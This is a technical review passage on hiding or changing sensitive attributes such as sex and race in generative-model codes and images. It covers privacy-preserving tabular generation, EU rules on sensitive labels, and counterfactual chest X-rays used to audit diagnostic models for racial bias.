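Some features relate to both the attribute and the task, so they don't fit neatly into either half of a two-way split. Ma and colleagues give these features their own code. Their model, which is a variational autoencoder and not a diffusion model, has one code for the task, one for the attribute, one for what the two share and one for everything else. In their face experiments, the task was to recognise a smile and the attribute was gender. Replacing only the attribute code changed the person's apparent gender, and replacing the shared code as well added make-up to women and moustaches to men.

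A classifier that used both the task code and the shared code recognised smiles in CelebA with 93.9% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the best of six earlier methods. It also had the smallest gap in error rates between men and women, at 0.021. However, reaching this accuracy requires the shared code, so the recipient also gets the information about moustaches that it contains.

The penalty can also miss information that the two codes carry only jointly. Ma and colleagues want the attribute code to provide no information about the predicted task label ŷ once the shared code is known, which requires a high entropy H(ŷ | z_S, z_R). They instead maximise H(ŷ | z_S), which is never smaller. Suppose that z_S and z_R are two coin tosses and that ŷ records whether they match. Neither code alone provides any information about ŷ, so the penalty is at its minimum, but together they determine ŷ. The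 penalty that keeps the attribute out of the task code has the same problem.

### The legal status of the labels

All these methods need an attribute label for each training example, and European data law restricts some of these labels. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, except in narrow cases (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception for correcting bias, which van Bekkum (2025) examines in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), replaced this with a new Article 4a, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it came into force. Under Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data only as far as strictly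 necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). The political agreement that preceded the final text also covered systems that are not high-risk (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*). EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the amendment for weakening or complicating the safeguards. Because the exception is for correcting bias, a hospital that wanted ethnicity labels only to make its codes more private would probably need another legal basis.

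### Training without attribute labels

Huang, Tsao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Diffusion Model*, try to avoid the labels. They fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on 100 portraits and 100 unrelated pictures. An added classifier, which they call the indicator, receives the denoised latent and predicts whether the picture is one of the portraits. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_noise + α · L_indicator

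Huang and colleagues argue that giving men and women the same label, "human face", encourages the model to rely on features that don't depend on sex. But the loss doesn't penalise a latent for revealing sex, and a network can recognise a face while also representing whether it looks male or female.

Gender balance improved in all six combinations of model and training set. In the best case, the distance between the share of men and one half fell from 33 percentage points without the indicator to 5 with it. FID rose from 83.8 to 99.4, so the images became less like the training portraits. When the training set had a sex ratio of 4, the distance fell only from 28 or 29 points to 22 or 23.

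The indicator probably didn't work as intended. Its predictions for new faces had an average entropy between 0.685 and 0.690 for both men and women, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss, so it gave nearly even odds that a face was a face. Huang and colleagues take the similarity between men and women as a sign that the indicator doesn't depend on sex, but an indicator that had learned nothing would also treat them alike. The improved balance may be a side effect of the changed loss or of differences between training runs. The experiment didn't test whether sex was harder to read from the latents.

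### Independence with differential privacy

Differential privacy protects individual records but leaves general associations in the data, such as the one between sex and income, so it can't replace an attribute penalty. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) combines both for tables of census data. Its model, FLIP, encodes each record with a variational autoencoder and generates new codes with a diffusion model. Only the autoencoder needs private training, because the diffusion model is trained only on the autoencoder's codes.

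The autoencoder first learns to reproduce the data. It then learns to make the codes of women and men more alike, while another term limits how far the codes move from where they were. The measure of likeness is a normalised form of HSIC. If the rows of A are the women's codes and the rows of B the men's, it is

‖A · Bᵀ‖² / (‖A · Aᵀ‖ · ‖B · Bᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This compares how the numbers in the code vary together within each group, and it isn't the HSIC between code and sex. A perfect score of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee independence. If every woman had the code (1, −1) and every man (−1, 1), the score would be 1 and the code would reveal everyone's sex.

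The evidence has to come from the generated records. Hyrup and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sex from the other columns and measured its balanced error rate, which is 50% if those columns reveal nothing about sex. A generator can also reach 50% by filling in the sex column at random while leaving the other columns unchanged. So they added a check called cluster balance, which infers each record's sex from the other columns and tests whether the records still form separate male and female clusters. The table shows changes relative to the real data, averaged over four datasets. The last column gives the AUROC for each dataset's usual task, such as predicting income.

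| Method | Error in predicting sex | Cluster balance | AUROC for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, private | +68% | +21% | −10% |
| FLIP, not private | +67% | +27% | −10% |
| PreFair, private | +26% | +5% | −16% |
| TabularARGN, private | +13% | +11% | −6% |
| FLDGM, not private | +49% | −66% | −31% |

The private versions use ε = 3, which means that one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 20, apart from a small chance of failure. At this level of privacy, FLIP's cluster balance was somewhat worse, but its usefulness was almost unchanged. FLDGM, the method of Ramachandranpillai and colleagues, penalises distance correlation before training the diffusion model. Its high error and much worse cluster balance suggest that it mostly randomised the sex column. However, Hyrup and colleagues could not reproduce FLDGM's published results, so this row may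 not represent the method fairly.

Balancing the groups also makes privacy harder to protect. FLIP trains on batches with equal numbers of women and men. If a dataset has twice as many men, each woman's record enters the batches twice as often as each man's. The bound on privacy loss grows with the square of this rate, so at the same noise level the bound would be four times as high for women as for men. FLIP compensates by setting the noise separately for each group.

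Independence can also produce impossible records. Hyrup and colleagues mention male wives, which appear because the "relationship" column in census data partly records sex.

### A benchmark for released images

Askari, Lyu and Sharma, in *DECO-Bench*, compare penalties in a setting where the data holder releases synthetic photographs and doesn't know what recipients will use them for. Race, in five groups, is the sensitive attribute, and the photographs should remain useful for recognising age and gender. Askari and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 through small added layers, which held less than 5% of the parameters, and applied one of three penalties to the features of these layers:

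- An adversary tries to predict race from the features.
- The same adversary works together with a mask that switches off the features that reveal race.
- A distance penalty moves people of different races closer together and people of the same race further apart.

The model then turned each real photograph into a synthetic one. To measure leakage and usefulness, the researchers trained new classifiers on the synthetic photographs and tested them on real ones. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy for two face collections.

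| Training images | FairFace: race | FairFace: age | FairFace: gender | UTKFace: race | UTKFace: age | UTKFace: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50.1 | 36.6 | 72.9 | 72.3 | 49.5 | 86.2 |
| Adversary | 41.6 | 33.8 | 70.5 | 62.6 | 41.2 | 81.7 |
| Adversary and mask | 37.1 | 34.4 | 68.8 | 63.6 | 40.2 | 83.6 |
| Distance penalty | 45.4 | 34.2 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 43.5 | 82.8 |

On FairFace, the adversary with the mask lowered accuracy by 13 points for race, but only 2 for age and 4 for gender. On UTKFace, the same method lowered accuracy slightly more for age than for race. The table has no row for synthetic images made without a penalty, so some of each drop may come from replacing real photographs with generated ones.

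The adversaries' own results were far more encouraging. In the same experiments, they predicted race with an accuracy of only 14% to 19% on FairFace and 8% to 14% on UTKFace, at or below the 20% that Askari and colleagues count as guessing. But some of these accuracies are identical to the second decimal in models with different training data. On UTKFace, for example, 16.87% appears both for a model trained on FairFace and for one trained on both collections. This would happen if the adversary put everyone in the same group, since its accuracy would then equal that group's share of the photographs. Such an adversary ignores the features, so its low accuracy doesn't show whether they still encode race.

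Askari and colleagues fine-tuned less than 5% of the model. They attribute the remaining leakage to the rest, which can still reconstruct race from the original photograph and the prompt. The prompt directly states the person's age, race and gender, and a penalty on internal features can't hide attributes that the user asks the model to draw.

Leakage on FairFace was much lower with an adversary trained on both collections. Race accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 55.1% for real photographs, and gender accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 78.3%. Adding more synthetic photographs from the same model raised race accuracy to 36.7%. It also rose with the other two penalties, from 31.1% to 45.9% with the mask and from 38.8% to 50.1% with the distance penalty. A small release can therefore look safer than it is, perhaps because the classifier used to test it has too few examples to learn from. With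 models trained only on UTKFace, however, adding photographs lowered race accuracy on FairFace for all three penalties. With the distance penalty it fell from 43.2% to 26.3%, the lowest figure in the benchmark.

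## Medical images, where sex, age and race are part of the anatomy

Anyone can look at a portrait and judge whether a method has hidden or changed the person's apparent race, but this check often isn't available for medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can recognise patients' self-reported race in X-rays and other scans. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody had known this was possible, and that expert radiologists apparently can't do it. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025), networks distinguished the chest X-rays of two racial groups with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. These networks were classifiers, but a diffusion model trained on the same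 images learns to reproduce whatever features the classifiers used.

### Anatomy or scanner

The cause seems to differ between types of image. For chest X-rays, earlier research suggests that equipment and settings contribute substantially. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions. It also found that race predictions were less accurate and transferred poorly, probably because the networks relied on other properties that differed between the groups.

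Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, tried to separate the two possible sources, anatomy and the way the scan was made. Both affect how bright tissue appears. They used two existing networks to split each scan into an anatomy image, which keeps the shapes and suppresses differences in contrast, and a contrast code of 512 numbers, which describes how the scan was made. Both networks learned by contrastive training, which makes the codes of matching inputs similar. The experiment therefore concerns the information in the scans, not the codes of a diffusion model.

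Avci and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the original scans, the anatomy images and the contrast codes, using the OASIS, ADNI and HCP collections. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. The columns for the same collection average three results, and those for another collection average the six results from training on one collection and testing on a different one.

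| Input | Sex, same collection | Sex, another collection | Race, same collection | Race, another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Anatomy image | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Contrast code | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The anatomy images predicted sex as well as the original scans did, and they worked better across collections. The contrast codes predicted sex fairly well within a collection but hardly at all across collections. Avci and colleagues conclude that most of the demographic information comes from anatomy, while the scanner contributes a weaker signal that is specific to each collection.

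The evidence is less clear for race. Within ADNI, accuracy fell from 0.97 on the original scans to 0.82 on the anatomy images, so contrast may matter more there. But ADNI has only 84 Black participants, too few for a precise result. Age is also hard to judge in HCP, because everyone is between about 23 and 36. If the ages follow a bell curve, guessing the average gives an error of about 2.8 years, and the classifier trained on the original scans was off by 2.7. In OASIS, guessing the average would give an error of about 7.3 years, and the classifier's error was 5.2 years with the original scans, 5.5 with anatomy and 6.3 with contrast.

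The separation was also incomplete. A probe was 42.5% accurate at identifying which of 15 groups of scanner settings had produced an anatomy image, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The contrast code explained 81% of the variance in the volume inside the skull, but a code computed only from the recorded scanner settings already explained 74%. Avci and colleagues therefore attribute most of this apparent leak to differences in who was scanned with which settings. Someone who has only the contrast code can still use that association to guess a patient's sex.

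### What it can mean to remove sex from a scan

Standardising the brightness of scans can't remove information that is in the shape of the brain. It would remove most of the information about these attributes only if that information were mainly in the contrast. Removing the differences in shape would hide more, but it would also remove signs of disease. The brain's fluid-filled ventricles grow with age, and also when brain tissue shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. A code that leaves out their size hides some information about age but is less useful for diagnosing dementia. Removing patients' identities from chest X-rays similarly made the images less useful for detecting findings such as an enlarged heart.

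Sometimes a more specific correction is possible. Suppose a woman has a skull volume of 1,400 cm³ and ventricles of 35 cm³, and a man has 1,600 cm³ and 40 cm³. The man's ventricles are larger, but ventricles fill 2.5% of both skulls. Storing this percentage instead of the two volumes hides the difference in head size while keeping the sign of brain shrinkage. It doesn't hide age, because the percentage also grows as people get older. More generally, Avci and colleagues recommend finding and controlling the specific features that carry demographic information.

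Before removing a sensitive attribute from a code, someone must decide what the code is for. When the task is one known diagnosis, conditional independence makes this decision explicit by requiring that the code reveal no more about the attribute than the diagnosis does. A hospital that shares codes for unspecified future research doesn't know which features the recipients will need, so it has no general way to remove sex and keep everything of medical value.

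Removing a sensitive attribute makes even less sense for a full image, because a chest X-ray can't leave out the patient's sex and still show a realistic chest. A generator can only replace one version of the anatomy with another, as in a counterfactual image.

### Changing race to test a diagnosis

Suppose a diagnostic model finds fluid around the lungs in 20% of patients in one racial group and 10% in another. The gap could reflect a real difference in disease or an unfair use of race. We could distinguish the two with a counterfactual image that shows the same patient, with the same disease, as a member of the other group. If the diagnosis changes, the model depends on race.

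*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for generating counterfactual images in three steps. Abduction infers everything about the image that the recorded attributes don't explain. Action changes one attribute, along with anything it causes. Prediction regenerates the image from what abduction inferred and the new attributes. In a diffusion model, DDIM inversion can perform the first step and ordinary denoising the third.

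Ma and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test. Their model treats an X-ray as x = g(a, z), where a is self-reported race and z stands for independent factors such as anatomy and disease. A diagnostic model passes if its expected answer for a given z is the same for every value of a. The generator is a latent diffusion model that receives race as a condition. An encoder first compresses the X-ray into a code z₀, and a further network m shifts this code:

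z̃₀ = z₀ + λ · m(z₀) / ‖m(z₀)‖

The vector m(z₀) sets the direction of the shift, and λ sets its length. Training adjusts m to minimise an estimate of the mutual information between the shifted code and race. The diffusion model then generates one version of the X-ray for each of the Asian, Black and White groups.

The diagnostic model examines all three versions. For each race a, the test multiplies the yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, by the predicted probability of disease. Suppose the White version gets a yes with probability 0.60, the Asian version a yes with 0.55, and the Black version a no with 0.45. The products are 0.60, 0.55 and 0, with an average of 0.38. If the patient is White, the test compares 0.60 with 0.38. A paired t-test then checks whether such differences average out to zero over all the patients. (The printed formula uses the sum of the products instead of their average.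 With three groups, even a model that ignored race would then usually fail.)

An average can hide changes that cancel out. If changing race made a model find disease in ten more patients and miss it in ten others, the average might stay the same even though twenty diagnoses had changed. The test is therefore better at finding consistent shifts than at proving that race makes no difference.

### Detection rates and false alarms

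Measuring how well the test works requires models whose dependence on race is known. Ma and colleagues first trained 1,000 classifiers of ten types on synthetic data, which consisted of lists of numbers rather than images. For each classifier, they computed the share of cases in which changing the sensitive attribute leaves the expected answer unchanged, and counted classifiers with a share below 0.8 as biased. For the X-rays, they trained 100 disease classifiers on each of two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested them on five findings.

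| Data | Biased models that the test flagged | Least biased models that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The last column gives what Ma and colleagues call false alarms. The test used a significance level of 5%, so it should flag only about 5% of models that don't depend on the attribute. But the least biased group also includes models whose answers change in up to a fifth of cases. Some of the false alarms may therefore be correct detections of a small dependence.

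How reliable an alarm is also depends on how common biased models are. At the CheXpert rates, if half the models tested are biased and the rest belong to the least biased group, 86% of alarms will be for biased models. If only one model in ten is biased, the share falls to 41%.

The results on X-rays are weaker evidence than those on synthetic data. Nobody knows what a real patient's X-ray would look like if the patient belonged to another group, so Ma and colleagues used the generator's own codes to sort the classifiers into more and less biased ones. A systematic error in the generator can therefore affect both the test and the standard used to judge it. They acknowledge that this measure can't fully capture true causal effects. The test still did better than comparing positive rates or true positive rates between groups, and versions without the shift raised more false alarms.

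### When the generator changes the disease

The test assumes that the generated versions differ only in race. If the generator also removes some fluid from the lungs, a fair model will correctly change its diagnosis, and a few such changes are enough to make it fail the test. If ten of 1,000 patients' yes-or-no diagnoses change in the same direction, a simple paired t-test gives a t-value of about 3.2, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. Conversely, a biased model that overlooks faint signs of disease in Black patients may pass if the generator makes those signs clearer when it changes race.

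Making the code independent of race can cause such errors. In the earlier example of a code made independent of age, changing the age label also changed the disease. Changing the race label can do the same if a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data.

Ma and colleagues found that probes could barely predict race from their generator's code after the shift. On CheXpert, a small neural network's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.52. A separate classifier recognised the requested race in 89% to 94% of the generated images. Another network distinguished real X-rays from ones with a changed race with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.58.

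However, this last check included only healthy patients, to keep disease from influencing the result, so it couldn't show whether the generator preserves disease in images of ill patients. Ma and colleagues warn that the generator could add features that a diagnostic model classifies as disease, and they recommend that radiologists inspect the images. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), all the classifiers were among the more biased models in both collections. They may really depend on race, but the generator may also have changed how the fluid looks in the images.

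### Attributes that become stronger

Direct evidence shows that generators can change a disease along with sex or race. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) studied pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR with a hierarchical variational autoencoder, not a diffusion model. They changed one attribute at a time, then used classifiers trained on real X-rays to recognise all the attributes. If the other attributes stay the same, they should be as easy to recognise as before.

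Attributes that the model was supposed to leave unchanged became easier to detect. When it changed a patient's sex, the AUROC for disease rose from 94.2% to 97.8%. When it changed the disease, the AUROC for race rose from 93.8% to 97.3%. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. For example, when the model turned an image of a healthy man into one of a woman, the patient looked healthier than before, although sex and disease were supposed to be independent.

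The cause was an extra training stage that rewarded the model when a classifier recognised the labels in its images. Suppose a patient has mild effusion, and the classifier gives effusion a probability of 0.65. Training for the label "effusion" rewards any change that moves this probability closer to 1, even if only the patient's race was supposed to change. Xia and colleagues replaced the labels of the unchanged attributes with the classifier's original probabilities, so the target in this example would stay at 0.65. The rise in disease AUROC after a change of sex then fell from 3.6 points to 0.3.

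Skipping the extra stage would also avoid amplification, but the model then often failed to make the intended change. The AUROC for the new sex was 92.8% without the stage, compared with 99.8% when the stage used the original labels and 99.7% when it used the corrected ones.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) traces another source of amplification in diffusion models to the use of one guidance weight for all conditions. When a model edits an image of a healthy man to show a woman, it receives the conditions "female" and "healthy", and a high weight strengthens both, even though only sex should change. Guidance favours an image that looks healthy with probability 0.9 over one with probability 0.6 by a factor of 1.5 at weight 1 and 3.4 at weight 3.

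Their method, factored guidance, gives the changed attributes cₐ and the unchanged ones cᵤ separate weights:

ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + wₐ · [ε̂(xₜ, t, cₐ) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)] + wᵤ · [ε̂(xₜ, t, cᵤ) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

A weight of 1 applies a condition at its normal strength, and the user can raise wₐ without raising wᵤ or retraining the model. When the model changed sex in MIMIC-CXR, the off-target change in AUROC was 10.7 points with a single weight and 0.6 with separate weights. The intended change was still clear, with the AUROC for sex rising by 7.6 points.

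The formula assumes that the two groups of attributes are independent given the noisy image. The user must also know in advance which attributes should change. Xia and colleagues treated sex, race and disease as independent in their test, but some diseases in elderly patients are partly a consequence of age. If a user asks for the same patient at 40, the guidance method can't determine whether the disease should remain, so the user has to decide.

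Amplification also makes an audit harder to interpret. If ill patients look more ill and healthy patients look healthier, the average diagnosis may hardly change, so a paired test of averages could miss the problem. Comparing error rates would make the diagnostic model look more accurate on generated images than on real ones.

### Keeping the rest of the patient

Separate weights limit what the new conditions change, but the generator also needs a good description of what should stay the same. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses a semantic code alongside the noise map from DDIM inversion. The semantic code guides every denoising step, as in a diffusion autoencoder. To produce a counterfactual image, the model keeps the semantic code and the noise map and changes only the attribute label.

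They tested this on portraits from CelebA-HQ by adding or removing glasses and smiles. The table compares the noise map alone with both codes, without guidance. The F1 score measures how reliably a classifier found the intended change, and perceptual distance measures how much the whole picture changed.

| Change | F1, noise map only | F1, both codes | Distance, noise map only | Distance, both codes |
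|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 94.1 | 93.3 | 0.119 | 0.077 |
| Smile | 95.7 | 92.3 | 0.102 | 0.050 |

The semantic code preserved more of the person but made the intended change slightly less reliable. Stronger guidance generally made the change more reliable but preserved less. In early experiments, changing a smile sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses, so Rasal and colleagues gave the model extra labels, including "male" and "bald", and held them fixed. They also developed a version that adjusts the empty condition at each denoising step to keep the new picture close to the original. This version preserved hairstyles and backgrounds better, but it takes about three minutes for a single image, whereas guidance without this adjustment takes about three and a half minutes for a batch of 128.

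The method doesn't prevent amplification by itself. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues, semantic abduction with strong guidance raised the AUROC by 12.9 points for smiling, but also by 3.0 points for "male". Factored guidance raised it by 13.1 points for smiling and lowered it by 1.5 points for "male".

Rasal and colleagues tested semantic abduction on an easier medical problem than changing a patient's sex. Radiographers sometimes place small markers on the skin before a mammogram, and the method removed 95% of the triangular markers and 92% of the circular ones. A marker isn't part of the breast, so the model can delete it and keep all the anatomy, whereas sex and age affect the anatomy itself. A semantic code that preserves the shape of a patient's chest also preserves much of the evidence of the patient's sex, so a code that preserves the patient better may make their sex harder to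 change. Rasal and colleagues don't guarantee that their code is free of the attribute.

### Generating combinations that are missing from the data

A generator can also create images of new patients instead of changing images of existing ones, which could help with groups that have few real images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC-CXR training data in which the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images each.

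CompDiff is a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that receives demographic attributes separately from the clinical text. A small network encodes age as a continuous number, and two tables hold vectors for sex and race. Further networks combine these into four tokens, one each for age, sex and race and one for their combination. The tokens are vectors that the U-Net processes through cross-attention, as it does the words of a prompt. During training, additional classifiers must recover each attribute from its own token.

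CompDiff's tokens provide separate controls for sex, age and race, but they aren't strictly disentangled. Each token also receives a summary of all three attributes, so the token for sex may contain information about age and race. CompDiff isn't designed to hide any of these attributes.

Ibrahim and colleagues removed 16 demographic combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and trained each generator three times on each reduced set. They compared CompDiff with RoentGen-v2, which puts the demographic attributes in the text prompt, and FairDiffusion, which also gives the groups different weights in training. On a version of FID based on radiological images, CompDiff had the best average score for all 16 missing combinations. Its average advantage was 2.36 over RoentGen-v2 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.71) and 1.25 over FairDiffusion (−0.08 to 2.57). The advantage over FairDiffusion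 is uncertain because the interval includes zero. With ordinary FID features, CompDiff was best for 12 of the 16 combinations.

Two radiologists also rated images of the missing combinations without knowing where they came from. They scored realism from 1 to 5 and agreement with the clinical text from −2 to 2.

| Source | Realism | Agreement with the text | Chosen as most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
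| CompDiff | 4.17 | 0.47 | 48% |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | 0.01 | 37% |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 7% |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | 0.75 | 92% |

CompDiff's images were clearly more realistic than RoentGen-v2's and about as realistic as FairDiffusion's, and they matched the clinical text better than either model's. The radiologists didn't judge whether an image looked like the X-ray of an Asian man over 80, and they probably couldn't have judged race. Checking those attributes depends on a classifier, which may detect traces of a particular hospital or scanner. On the ordinary test data, the classifier identified the requested race in 95% of CompDiff's images, a slightly lower share than for the other two generators.

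In tests of simpler versions, replacing the four tokens with one made control over age and race too weak. When the attributes shared one encoder, or when training no longer required the tokens to identify them, the generated images showed the correct sex only about half the time. How the attributes were combined mattered less, since a simpler network worked about as well on the missing combinations.

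Generated images can also help audit a diagnostic model on rare groups. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated one classifier's AUROC in 27 combinations and compared the estimates with results from a larger set of real X-rays. For the nine rarest combinations, the average error was 0.023 with CompDiff's images and 0.074 with a small real test set of 6 to 47 images per combination. For the nine most common, the real test set had the lower error, 0.010 compared with 0.038. Generated images are therefore most useful where real ones are scarce, but those are also the groups where it is hardest to check whether the generator draws the disease correctly.
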